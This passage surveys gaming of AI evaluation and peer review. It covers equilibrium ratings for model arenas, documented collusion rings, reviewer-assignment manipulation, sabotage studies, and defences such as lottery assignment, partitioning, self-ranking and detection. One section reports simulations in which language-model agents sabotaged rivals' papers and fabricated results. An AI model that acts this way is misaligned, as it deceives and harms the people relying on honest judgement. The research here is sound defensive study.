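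The weights also distort the scores. At 0.75, a win by the second-ranked model counts 0.625 times as much as a win by the first-ranked model. If the two models beat each other equally often, the calculation would treat the first-ranked model as having won 62% of the votes. Arena's scores would no longer predict how often one model beats another, which is their main use now.

### Equilibrium ratings

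Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, stop averaging over prompts altogether. They treat evaluation as a game with three players:

1. The prompt player picks a prompt, and scores when it separates the two models clearly.
2. The "king" picks a model, and scores when that model gives the better answer.
3. The "rebel" picks a model to beat the king's, and pays a penalty for choosing the same one.

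A computer then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices (possibly random) in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it.

Adding copies of a prompt gives the prompt player no new options. But a game can have many equilibria, and a careless method of choosing among them could still favour a prompt with many copies. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a method that treats all copies as a single prompt.

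Liu and colleagues tested equilibrium ratings on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as both the judge and the top-ranked contestant. When they added 250 copies of prompts on which it did badly, it fell several places under ordinary ratings but stayed first under equilibrium ratings, even with 500 copies. They warn that an AI judge may favour its own answers, so the test is better evidence of how stable the ratings are than of which model was best.

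The guarantee covers exact copies. Reworded prompts weaken it, though only gradually in the reported tests. Adding a new prompt that separates the leading models could change the ratings substantially, because a few such prompts largely determine them. The method also relies on every judgement being sincere, so it does not protect against dishonest votes.

Arena couldn't easily adopt it anyway. The calculation needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt, and Liu and colleagues collected eight judgements for each, or 544,000 in all. An Arena visitor compares one pair on a prompt that perhaps nobody else will type. With the 427 models Arena listed in November 2026, a single prompt would need more than 90,000 comparisons.

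If a third of Arena's users ask about code, code makes up about a third of each model's score, and many readers would want that. Equilibrium ratings, by contrast, give a need no extra weight for being common. This protects them against people who repeat a prompt to rig the result, but it also discards the information that honest repetition provides about how people use these models.

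## How do reviewers who are also authors help allies and hurt rivals?

Most people who vote on Arena have no model of their own in the ranking, but many reviewers at a large AI conference have submitted papers to it. Leading conferences accept only about 15% to 25% of submissions, so a reviewer can gain by giving an ally's paper a higher mark than it deserves. A reviewer can also gain by sabotage, which means giving a rival's paper a lower mark than the reviewer thinks it deserves.

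### Documented cases

In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, Michael Littman, a computer scientist who had helped organise several large conferences, described a collusion ring at an unnamed AI conference. Members told one another the titles of their papers, so they could recognise each other's work even though the conference hid authors' names. They concealed their conflicts of interest and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews. Members occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered, and some changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

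Littman withheld the details, including what exposed the ring, because he thought naming names could do more harm than good. He wrote that the programme chairs had spent "countless hours" on their analysis and that he had no reason to doubt them, but outsiders can't check the account. He did explain why one friendly reviewer helps so much. In 2014 the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same tenth of its submissions, and each rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

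A case from computer architecture is much better documented. In June 2019 researchers complained about the reviewing at ISCA, a leading conference. Two inquiries found no tangible evidence of wrongdoing, but in January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference. ACM, the professional society that co-sponsored it, hired lawyers and forensic investigators, who spent more than 800 hours gathering evidence. According to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores and asked others to draft supportive messages to post in the review system. The heaviest penalty was a 15-year ban on publishing and reviewing.

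*Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a professor at the University of Florida had his graduate student write comments supporting the student's own paper. The professor passed the comments to the reviewers, and reviewers twice posted them as their own. ACM revoked the professor's membership in June 2021. The people involved could influence reviewers who already had the paper, so they did not need to manipulate bids. The investigators' evidence was largely private messages, which conference organisers don't normally see, so it is not surprising that the first two inquiries failed.

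Some authors have tried to review their own papers. In 2024 and 2025, staff at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most leading AI conferences, found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025, *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*). A dishonest author would sign up under another researcher's name and publication record, then try to get assigned to papers submitted under the author's real name. All 94 profiles had working email addresses, 92 of them at reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create email aliases, so an address that resembles a professor's name may belong to somebody else.

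In November 2025 a software bug exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Somebody copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the total, and circulated them online. ICLR reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and said outsiders had harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. The organisers restored all reviews to their state before the discussion period, gave every paper a new area chair, and began rejecting papers by people who had tried to collude. In its 2026 rules, ICML, a third large conference, warned of "cascading" rejections for collusion.

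### Strangers who trade reviews

Nobody knows how common collusion is. Known cases have emerged from complaints, leaks and investigations, and conferences do not release the bidding data researchers would need to count cases systematically. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found public posts by reviewers seeking partners for a named conference. Each partner would bid on the other's paper and, if assigned to it, give it a high score. Such posts appear every submission cycle. They show that people try to collude, but not how many find a partner or get the assignment they want.

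Strangers who agree to trade good reviews have a reason to break the agreement that old friends may not have. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, writing an undeserved good review takes effort, risks punishment and does nothing for the reviewer's own paper. Suppose a good review is worth 10 points to the author who receives it, and the reviewer loses 2 points by writing it. If both partners keep the agreement, each gains 8. If only one keeps it, the other gains 10. Breaking it saves 2 points whatever the partner does, so two selfish strangers who trade only once will both break it. Making publication more valuable doesn't change this, because a partner who breaks the agreement still saves 2 points.

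Xing and Brian argue that repetition makes these bargains possible. Conference deadlines recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and members of a recruitment group can remember who failed to deliver. In the example, a partner who cheats saves 2 points now but loses 8 in every later round. The partner therefore does better by keeping the bargain, even if each round has only a one-in-four chance of leading to another.

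In their simulated conference, a pact between two people raised each partner's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, yet the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed. Many papers near the cutoff are about equally good, so replacing one with another harms the displaced paper's authors without making the conference noticeably worse. Organisers who look only at overall statistics would miss this harm.

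Colluding reviewers' bids can also look innocent, because two specialists who bid on each other's papers might simply work on the same topic. In *CABAL* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues simulated collusion rings whose members had real expertise in one another's subjects. The rings left only a modest trace in the conference's scores. The researchers concluded that mutual bids should prompt further investigation but do not prove misconduct.

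### Manipulating the match without bids

Some conferences have dropped bidding to make collusion harder. The chairs of ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference, assigned all reviewers themselves in 2021. Larger conferences can't do this by hand, so those without bidding depend on software that compares each submission with reviewers' earlier papers. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluders can manipulate this comparison too.

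The software the researchers studied reads only titles and abstracts. In the simulated attacks, the reviewer removed some past papers from their profile, and the author reworded the submission's abstract to resemble the remaining ones. The researchers tested this on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They ranked all reviewers by similarity to a paper and checked how far the colluding reviewer rose.

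| Reviewer's original rank | Rose to first | Rose to the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 67% |

OpenReview treats a reviewer ranked below 100th as having no similarity to the paper, so most of these reviewers would have had almost no chance of being assigned it honestly. A place in the top five makes an assignment likely, because most papers receive three to six reviewers, but doesn't guarantee it, because the software also balances workloads. Even when the author changed nothing, 41% of the reviewers who started at 101st reached the top five by shortening their profiles.

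One defence is to require a longer list of past papers. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah found in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that only 19% of reviewers who started at about 101st reached the top five when they had to keep ten papers. The other defence is to average the similarities between the submission and each of the reviewer's past papers. Many conferences use the highest similarity instead, so an author needs to imitate only one of those papers. With complete profiles, 49% of attacks succeeded when the software used the highest similarity, compared with 32% when it used the average.

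Averaging works only if reviewers can't shorten their lists, because a reviewer who lists one paper is scored on that paper alone. A conference that uses averaging therefore also needs a minimum list length. Both measures can worsen matches for honest reviewers. A researcher who has changed fields may have good reason to remove old papers, and the highest similarity usually identifies suitable reviewers more accurately than the average. Hsieh and colleagues suggest a compromise, such as the 75th percentile of a reviewer's similarities.

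They also tested whether honest reviewers would notice the changes. Fifty-eight researchers wrote 116 short reviews of papers whose abstracts a language model had either manipulated or only paraphrased. Reviewers said that the abstract didn't match the paper in about 24% of the reviews of manipulated abstracts, compared with 6% for the paraphrased ones, but nobody suspected cheating. Real colluders would probably attract fewer complaints, since they could correct awkward wording and edit the rest of the paper to match. The platform introduced safeguards after learning of the results, and a major AI conference has used them, so the success rates may no longer apply everywhere.

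### Why a large conference offers little protection

A small group of allies would rarely review one another at a huge conference if the organisers assigned reviewers at random. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a conference's size protects against this and simulates what happens when reviewers can bid on papers.

Suppose there are $A$ people in the pool, including the author, and $m$ of the others are the author's allies. Each paper gets $R$ reviewers. Each place on the panel has a probability of $m/(A-1)$ of going to an ally, so the expected number of allies on the panel is

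$$E = \frac{Rm}{A-1}.$$

Li and colleagues call $E$ the exposure index. The chance of getting at least one ally is at most $E$, because every panel that includes an ally adds at least one to the expected count. The chance is at least $1-e^{-E}$, which is close to $E$ when $E$ is small.

In a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. With four reviews per paper and 10,000 reviewers, $E = 4 \times 19/9{,}999 \approx 0.0076$, so fewer than 1% of the ring's papers will get an ally as a reviewer. An undeserved top mark changes the decision for only about 31% of the papers that receive one, because the rest would have been accepted or rejected anyway. Multiplying 0.0076 by 0.31 gives about 0.24%, which is close to the simulation's result that 0.243% of the ring's papers were accepted because of collusion.

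The protection is much weaker in a small pool:

| Reviewers in the pool | Exposure index | Chance of at least one ally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.76% |

The relevant pool is the people who might plausibly review a given paper. A conference with 10,000 reviewers in 100 separate specialities has pools of about 100, and collusion rings often form within a speciality. Growth protects the conference from these rings only if it adds reviewers to each pool.

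Bids remove even this protection. Suppose that each ally bids on the paper and each bid has a probability $\pi$ of success. All $m$ bids fail with probability $(1-\pi)^m$, so the chance that at least one ally gets the paper is at least

$$1-(1-\pi)^m.$$

The size of the reviewer pool doesn't affect this chance, because a bid names a particular paper and adding thousands of reviewers who didn't bid on it makes no difference. With 19 allies and a 30% success rate, the chance that at least one ally gets the paper is $1-0.7^{19}$, or 99.9%. On average 5.7 of the 19 bids would succeed if there were room, but the panel has only four places, so allies will usually fill most or all of it.

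The table shows the share of a ring's papers that collusion won in the simulated pool of 10,000.

| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055% | 0.243% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

The simulated conference accepts 27% of papers. Collusion gets another 71.0% of the ring's papers accepted, so almost all of them get in if they are otherwise typical. To keep the chance of an ally reviewing a paper below 10%, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of bids from a ring of 20, or 2.6% from a ring of five. Organisers can't tell which bids come from allies, so they would have to limit honest bids just as severely.

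Using fewer reviewers also helps a ring, because each mark then has more weight. With bidding, reducing the panel from four to two raised a five-person ring's success from 30% to 46%. Ignoring the highest and lowest marks removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50, but this can discard at most one ally's inflated mark per panel.

Li and colleagues adjusted their simulation to match public statistics on honest reviewing. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, for example, a second committee reversed 23% of decisions, compared with 27% in the simulation. The simulation is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often one inflated mark changes a decision. But public statistics don't show how many rings exist, how large they are or how often their bids succeed. The 30% success rate is an assumption, so the 71.0% is an estimate of what such a ring could achieve, not a measurement from a real one.

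Real rings might also do worse than simulated ones because an area chair can discount a suspiciously generous review, while the simulated conference accepts papers purely by average mark. The formula for bids also assumes that they succeed at the same rate however large the conference is. If more people compete to review each paper as the conference grows, that rate will fall, and a larger conference will again offer some protection.

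### Marking down rivals

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied sabotage in a laboratory version of scientific publishing. The 144 participants made images on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and judged one another's work. Each reviewer scored three images a round from 0 to 10 without knowing who had made them, and the exhibitions displayed images with high scores.

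The experimenters varied whether a rival's success reduced a reviewer's reward. Some participants received a fixed reward for every image on display. Others shared the reward with everyone whose work the exhibition accepted, so a reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition earned more if a rival failed. Balietti wrote in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that many reviewers in the second group deliberately marked down their direct competitors. Reviewers in that group also agreed with one another less.

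To check the quality of the images, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the experiment. Competition raised the rejection rate but did not improve the average quality of the displayed images, because reviewers rejected more of the good ones too. It did make the images more varied and innovative. Because the experimenters controlled the payments, this is good evidence that competition can cause sabotage. It is weaker evidence of how much sabotage to expect at a conference, where one rival's success hurts a reviewer far less than it did in the game.

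Field evidence comes from Threadless, an online community that runs design contests. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings that members gave one another's designs over ten years. Members did not enter every contest, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings when competing and when not, controlling for design quality. Skilled designers were up to 6% more likely to give a skilled rival zero stars when both were competing for the same prize.

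In 2005 Threadless raised its weekly prize from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Before the change, competing had made entrants 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a zero. In the six months after it, competing entrants became 2.2 points more likely to give a zero than they would otherwise have been, so the larger prize removed over half of their leniency. Neutral raters thought the designs had improved, so honest ratings should have included fewer zeros. Riedl and colleagues found that skilled entrants were hard on the people who could beat them and lenient towards the rest.

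They estimate that sabotage changed the winner in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. Members could also rate their own designs. Of those who had the chance, 86% did, and 97% of these ratings were five stars. Self-rating changed the winner in only 1.4% of contests, because a bonus that nearly everyone adds mostly cancels out, whereas sabotage lowers the ratings of the strongest entries.

Sabotage should be harder at a conference than on Threadless, where a member could give a zero anonymously with one click. A conference reviewer has to write a report and may have to defend it to colleagues. But each paper gets only three or four marks, so an unfairly low one does more damage.

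### Why a ring has more to gain from sabotage

A reviewer who gets a rival's paper rejected frees one place at the conference but can't choose which paper takes it. If 200 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and one of them is the reviewer's, sabotage gives the reviewer a 0.5% chance of getting it accepted, which may not justify even a small risk of punishment.

A ring gains more from sabotage than a reviewer acting alone, while the risk to the saboteur is the same. If each of the ring's 20 members has one of those 200 papers, the freed place has a 10% chance of going to a member. In general, if $Q$ rejected papers could move up and each of $k$ members has $q$ of them, one successful act of sabotage gains the ring an expected $kq/Q$ acceptances, compared with $q/Q$ for a reviewer acting alone.

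This assumes that members value an ally's acceptance as much as their own. A supervisor might value students' acceptances this much, but two strangers who met through a recruitment post probably would not value each other's. In Li and colleagues' simulations, where members did value both equally, rings always gained more when they could sabotage outsiders as well as help allies.

Collusion and sabotage also harm a conference in different ways. For every 1% of dishonest reviews, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers and sabotage changed 0.7%. Colluders give top marks to papers their ring wants accepted, while saboteurs spread their low marks over many rivals' papers, most of which would be accepted or rejected anyway. But sabotage lowered the correlation between marks and quality by 0.20, while collusion barely changed it. Sabotage would therefore do more to mislead authors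 who use their marks to decide what to improve.

Some conference rules make a low mark more damaging. In one set of simulations, authors with better past marks could submit more papers in later rounds, so sabotage also hurt a rival's chances in those rounds. Reviewers took 61% of their opportunities to sabotage under this rule, compared with 10% when everyone had the same limit. The total value of accepted papers fell by 13.5% under this rule and by 1.5% under the equal limit.

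ICLR's 2027 rules count only authors with accepted papers at major conferences as qualified reviewers. Li and colleagues simulated a similar rule at a growing conference. With honest reviewing, established authors' acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers'. When reviewers could collude and sabotage, the gap grew to 2.7 points. Reviewers could mark down newcomers' papers, but newcomers couldn't review anyone's.

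Rings can also hurt other rings. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 competed in a pool of 100, members of the three smallest did worse than if nobody had colluded. With only one ring, the gain per member was largest at about 35 members, who each had 84% more papers accepted, or 128% more with sabotage. A ring that includes most of the pool has fewer outsiders to displace, and its members compete more with one another.

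When simulated researchers could choose their own allies, limiting each to five kept the loss in the value of accepted papers to 0.6%. Without a limit, they allied with about half of their pool, and the loss rose to 35%. A larger pool still reduced the loss when assignment was random. Researchers with about 100 allies each caused a loss of 18.3% in a pool of 250, but only 2.7% in a pool of 1,000, as the exposure index would suggest.

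### Rings of language models

In most of these simulations, agents used a formula to pick the action that would bring the most acceptances. Li and colleagues also ran 90 smaller conferences in which language models made the decisions. Each conference had 50 agents, and the conferences with fixed rings had two rings of five. Reviewers were told the rules, the payoffs and the small risk of an audit, and chose whether to mark honestly. The table shows how often reviewers took opportunities to sabotage when every author had the same submission limit.

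| Model | Goal given to ring members | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Their own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | The ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Their own acceptances | 26% | 15% |

A ring member who cares only about their own papers has no more reason to sabotage than anyone else, and agents that followed the formula sabotaged no more often in rings than outside them. Language models, however, sabotaged more often in rings. Li and colleagues attribute this to in-group bias, a tendency to favour members of one's own group. The instructions may also have encouraged it, because they described members as belonging to an informal alliance and listed their allies' papers. A test that kept the list but described the five as strangers could help separate the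 two explanations.

The games are weak evidence about human reviewers. Qwen's authors fabricated results in more than half of their papers, while DeepSeek's did so in fewer than 1%. In DeepSeek's games, allowing sabotage raised the total value of accepted papers by 8.4% under the fixed limit, but lowered it when agents followed the formula. One likely reason for the increase is that DeepSeek's authors submitted nothing in 13% of their decisions when all reviewing was honest, but in only 7% when reviewers could sabotage them.

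## Which review procedures remove the gain from collusion and sabotage?

A reviewer can help an ally only if assigned the ally's paper, so organisers can fight collusion by making assignments unpredictable. A reviewer gains from sabotage only if a low mark for a rival improves the reviewer's own chances, so organisers can keep reviewers away from papers that compete with theirs. Organisers can also compare reviewers' marks with authors' rankings of their own papers, or look for cheats and punish them.

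### Assigning reviewers by lottery

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a limit on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Let $S_{rp}$ be the match score between reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and $F_{rp}$ the probability that $r$ reviews $p$. A computer finds the probabilities that solve

$$\max_F \sum_{r,p} S_{rp}F_{rp} \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_{rp} \le q,$$

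where $q$ is the limit. The usual conditions on workloads and panel sizes still apply. The computer then draws one complete assignment according to these probabilities.

Suppose three papers need one reviewer each, and the match scores are as follows.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Cara | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The usual method gives Ana paper 1, Ben paper 2 and Cara paper 3, for a total score of 24. If each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper is limited to 50%, the best solution is a coin toss between that assignment and one that gives Ana paper 2, Ben paper 3 and Cara paper 1, for a total of 13. The average is 18.5, or 77% of the best total. In return, Ana can't guarantee that she gets paper 1, even if its author is a friend and she bids eagerly enough to raise her score for it from 9 to 100. Her chance of getting it is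 still 50%.

The guarantee holds regardless of reviewers' bids or motives, so it also covers a reviewer who wants a paper in order to sabotage it. The loss in match quality is smaller at a real conference, where most papers have several suitable reviewers. On match scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the highest possible total score. Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, this got the paper for the eighth-best match, who would never have been assigned it without bidding. Even the hundredth-best match had more than a one-in-four chance of getting it.

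AAAI, another large AI conference, used randomised assignment in 2022. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) estimated from reviews at AAAI and a small workshop that the randomness lowered review quality only marginally. This is better evidence than the 90.8%, because a match score only predicts how good a review will be. The paper also found that weighting text similarity between papers more heavily relative to bids improved the reviews. A conference could therefore rely less on bids without much loss, although colluders can manipulate text similarity too.

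A 50% limit on each reviewer's chance of being assigned a paper does little against a collusion ring. If an author has four allies and each has an independent 50% chance of getting the paper, at least one will get it 94% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest using this kind of limit to enforce their much stricter ceiling, which for a ring of 20 is 0.55% per ally. But if that ceiling applies to everyone and the paper needs four reviewers, the draw must include at least 728 people, and few specialities have that many experts.

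Organisers can also forbid two reviewers from the same institution to judge the same paper. In the ICLR 2018 test, with reviewers divided at random into groups of 15, adding this rule did not reduce match quality. It stops two colleagues from outvoting an honest third reviewer, but not allies whose connection the organisers don't know about.

### Keeping competitors apart

Partition rules are meant to prevent sabotage. In the simplest version, organisers split the authors into two groups, reserve a fixed number of places for each, and have each group review only the other's papers. Reviewers can influence which of the other group's papers are accepted, but they can't affect the competition within their own group. This makes the rule strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by acting dishonestly, as long as each cares only about getting their own paper accepted.

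Each group needs its own fixed number of places. If both groups competed for the same places, a reviewer in group A could still free one for a paper in group A by marking down a paper from group B.

Giving each group a fixed number of places also causes the main loss of quality, because the best papers may not divide evenly between the groups. Suppose 40 papers compete for ten places, reviewers judge perfectly, and the papers are split at random into two groups of 20 with five places each. On average, about one of the ten best papers loses its place to a weaker one. The proportion of papers displaced falls as a conference grows. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, and a random split of that size would displace only about 25 papers.

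The loss is larger if the groups differ systematically, for instance because one contains a stronger research field. Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Strategyproof Peer Selection Using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2019). They use three or more groups, and each reviewer divides a fixed number of points among papers outside their own group. A group's share of the places depends on the points it receives. All of a reviewer's points go to other groups, so they can't raise their own group's share.

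Partitioning is harder when papers have co-authors, who must all be in the same group because each would benefit from sabotage that helped their joint paper. Yichong Xu and colleagues adapted partitioning to conferences in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2019) and found that the submissions to ICLR 2017 could be split this way. The much larger conferences of 2026 would be more difficult to split, because a senior researcher with 15 papers would have to be in the same group as all of their co-authors. Organisers might have to excuse such people from reviewing. Splitting a small speciality in two also halves the number of experts available for each paper.

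No rule without randomness can both prevent strategic voting and ensure that the only person who receives a vote wins. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, compete for one prize, and each may vote for the other or abstain. If both receive votes, the rule must pick one of them, say Ana. Ben can then win by withdrawing his vote for her, because he becomes the only one with a vote.

Noga Alon and colleagues proved in *Sum of Us* (2011) that when people choose winners from among themselves, no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee the winners any fixed fraction of the votes that the most popular candidates received. A rule that randomly partitions the people into groups can guarantee at least a quarter of those votes on average, and nearly all of them when there are many winners. Xu and colleagues proved a related result for conferences, that a strategyproof procedure cannot always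 respect reviewers' unanimous preference between two papers.

Partitioning also doesn't prevent collusion, because allies in opposite groups can still trade good reviews. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing strategyproof rules don't protect against groups acting together. Organisers could put known allies in the same group, where they would never review each other, but collusion rings hide their connections. These difficulties may help explain why the large AI conferences have concentrated on other remedies.

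### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Many authors submit several papers to the same conference and have a good idea of which is best. In 2021 the statistician Weijie Su proposed using this knowledge to correct reviewers' errors. Under his isotonic mechanism, each author ranks their own papers, and the conference then changes the review scores as little as possible to fit that order.

Suppose an author ranks papers X, Y and Z from best to worst, and reviewers give them average scores of 6, 4 and 7. The mechanism finds the scores that minimise

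$$(6-r_X)^2+(4-r_Y)^2+(7-r_Z)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_X \ge r_Y \ge r_Z.$$

The scores of Y and Z are in the wrong order, so each paper receives their average, 5.5. X can keep its 6. The total is still 17, because a ranking can only move points between an author's own papers. You-Rank-We-Rank, the rule for clones on Arena, instead lowers the score that contradicts the ranking.

Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if they know the true order and their benefit from each paper is convex, meaning that each extra point in its adjusted score is worth at least as much to them as the one before. A false ranking merges scores that should be apart, and authors with convex benefits prefer them apart.

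| Ranking submitted | Adjusted scores | Benefit if it equals the score squared | Papers scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8, 6, 4 | 116 | 2 |
| Reversed | 6, 6, 6 | 108 | 3 |

An author whose benefit is a convex function of the score, such as its square, does best by ranking their papers honestly. But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, an author who wants as many acceptances as possible does best by reversing the ranking, so that the strongest paper raises the weakest one's score. This is a serious weakness, because many authors probably want more acceptances. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) avoids it for awards. If each author may nominate only one paper, honesty is optimal even when the benefit isn't convex.

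Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, using 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 submissions. They adjusted one randomly chosen review score for each paper and checked how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

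Some of that improvement may come from averaging rather than from what authors know. Authors' top-ranked papers scored only 0.3 points higher on average than their bottom-ranked ones. When papers are that similar, averaging two noisy scores can reduce error even if the ranking is random. Other results suggest that authors do know something useful. Authors had ranked three of the conference's six outstanding papers, and they put all three first. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) reports that authors' favourites also received twice as many citations over 16 months as their lowest-ranked papers, though authors may have promoted their favourites more.

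The authors in these tests had no reason to lie, because ICML had promised not to use their rankings in decisions. Only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. For example, a professor might rank a student's paper first to help the student find a job.

ICML first put the rankings to real use in 2026, and did so cautiously. Participation was optional. The software sorted papers into categories by the size of the gap between their original and adjusted scores. Area chairs saw only a paper's category, not whether the author thought the score too high or too low. They could then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. To combine co-authors' rankings, the conference averaged the adjusted scores, because this method had reduced error most. But Su and colleagues had noted that averaging doesn't generally guarantee honest ranking, while the two less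 accurate methods do under certain conditions.

Self-ranking should expose sabotage better than collusion. If a rival gives an author's best paper an unfairly low mark, the author's honest ranking will contradict the score, and the paper may get another reviewer. But an author whose weak paper gets a high mark from an ally can rank that paper first, which removes the contradiction. Authors with only one paper can't use self-ranking, although 77% of ICML submissions in 2023 had at least one author with several.

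In *Rejoinder*, their reply to critics, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that authors may learn to game the rankings over several conferences, or submit extra weak papers to change them. A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 is meant to measure how a ranking's length affects the benefit.

### Looking for rings

Collusion rings are hard to detect from bidding records, even though two people who bid on each other's papers look suspicious. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, planted colluders in two realistic sets of bids and ran existing fraud-detection programs on them. In one set, colluders could be assigned up to 30% of one another's papers without being detected. Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no program produced a list that overlapped with the true ring by more than 31%.

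*CABAL* helps explain the failure. Honest specialists can bid much as colluders do, and some detectors treated "high" and "very high" bids alike, which hid one of the few differences between the two groups. Several detectors also returned only one suspicious group, though the simulation contained 8 or 20 collusion rings.

Rabinovitz and colleagues examine the effects of reviews rather than bids. Their program removes a suspected group's reviews and recalculates which papers the conference would accept. It then checks whether the group's own papers do worse, whether outsiders' scores rise, and whether reviewers disagreed unusually sharply about the group's papers. A group looks suspicious if removing its reviews has a far larger effect than removing those of random groups of the same size.

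In a test on ICLR 2021 data with artificial rings, the program's broad list included about 80% of the colluders, but with larger rings only about 55% of the people on it were guilty. For larger rings, a stricter list included only about 20% of the colluders, but over 90% of the people on it were guilty. In a ring of 100, the broad list would therefore include about 80 colluders and 65 innocent people, while the strict list would include about 20 colluders and two innocent people.

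Small rings are much harder to find. The broad list contained about 150 people even when the ring was small, so with a ring of 20, at least 130 would be innocent. The strict list was statistically significant in every trial only once the ring reached about 120 people. These rings were also blatant, giving allies nearly full marks and outsiders less than half.

To limit false alarms, the program caps the probability of flagging any group at 1% when the differences are due to chance. But ICLR's public data hides who reviewed what, so the researchers assigned identities at random. Their honest conference therefore contained no group of specialists who sincerely admired one another's work. A real conference might contain such a group, and it could look much like a ring when compared with randomly picked reviewers.

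*Catch Me if I Can* (2021), by Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues, presents a test for settings where people rank one another's work. The test checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own entries more than would be expected if the entries belonged to someone else. A positive result shows that some people are marking strategically but doesn't identify them, so organisers can't use it to punish anyone. They can use it to decide whether they need a partition.

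### Punishing one author through another

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions for collusion, whatever their merit. In its 2026 rules, ICML also warned that it might reject every paper by any author of an offending paper, even if that author knew nothing about the offence. If a paper has five authors and each has four other papers with different people, one violation could lead to 21 rejections. The organisers want group leaders, whose names are on many papers, to supervise their co-authors.

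A penalty can make collusion unprofitable even when organisers rarely catch anyone. Suppose papers normally have a 27% chance of acceptance, as at ICLR 2026, and a pact adds the 3.2 percentage points from Xing and Brian's simulation. An author who would lose only one paper if caught gains from the pact unless the chance of getting caught is above about 11%. For an author who would lose five papers, a 2.3% chance is enough to remove the gain. But authors must believe the penalty will be applied, and collusion is hard to prove.

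ICML has shown that it will reject papers for a reviewer's conduct. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) announced that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on using AI. None of these cases concerned collusion. After the 2025 identity leak, ICLR punished collusion by banning offenders from its community and rejecting their papers.

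Severe penalties make false accusations more harmful, and even an accurate detector will produce many if colluders are rare. Suppose 1% of ICLR 2026's 18,054 reviewers colluded, and a test caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest reviewers. It would flag about 144 colluders and 179 honest reviewers. ICML may also give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask, so a mistake could affect someone for years. Some cheats have created reviewer accounts in other researchers' names, so punishing the person named on an account risks punishing the wrong person.

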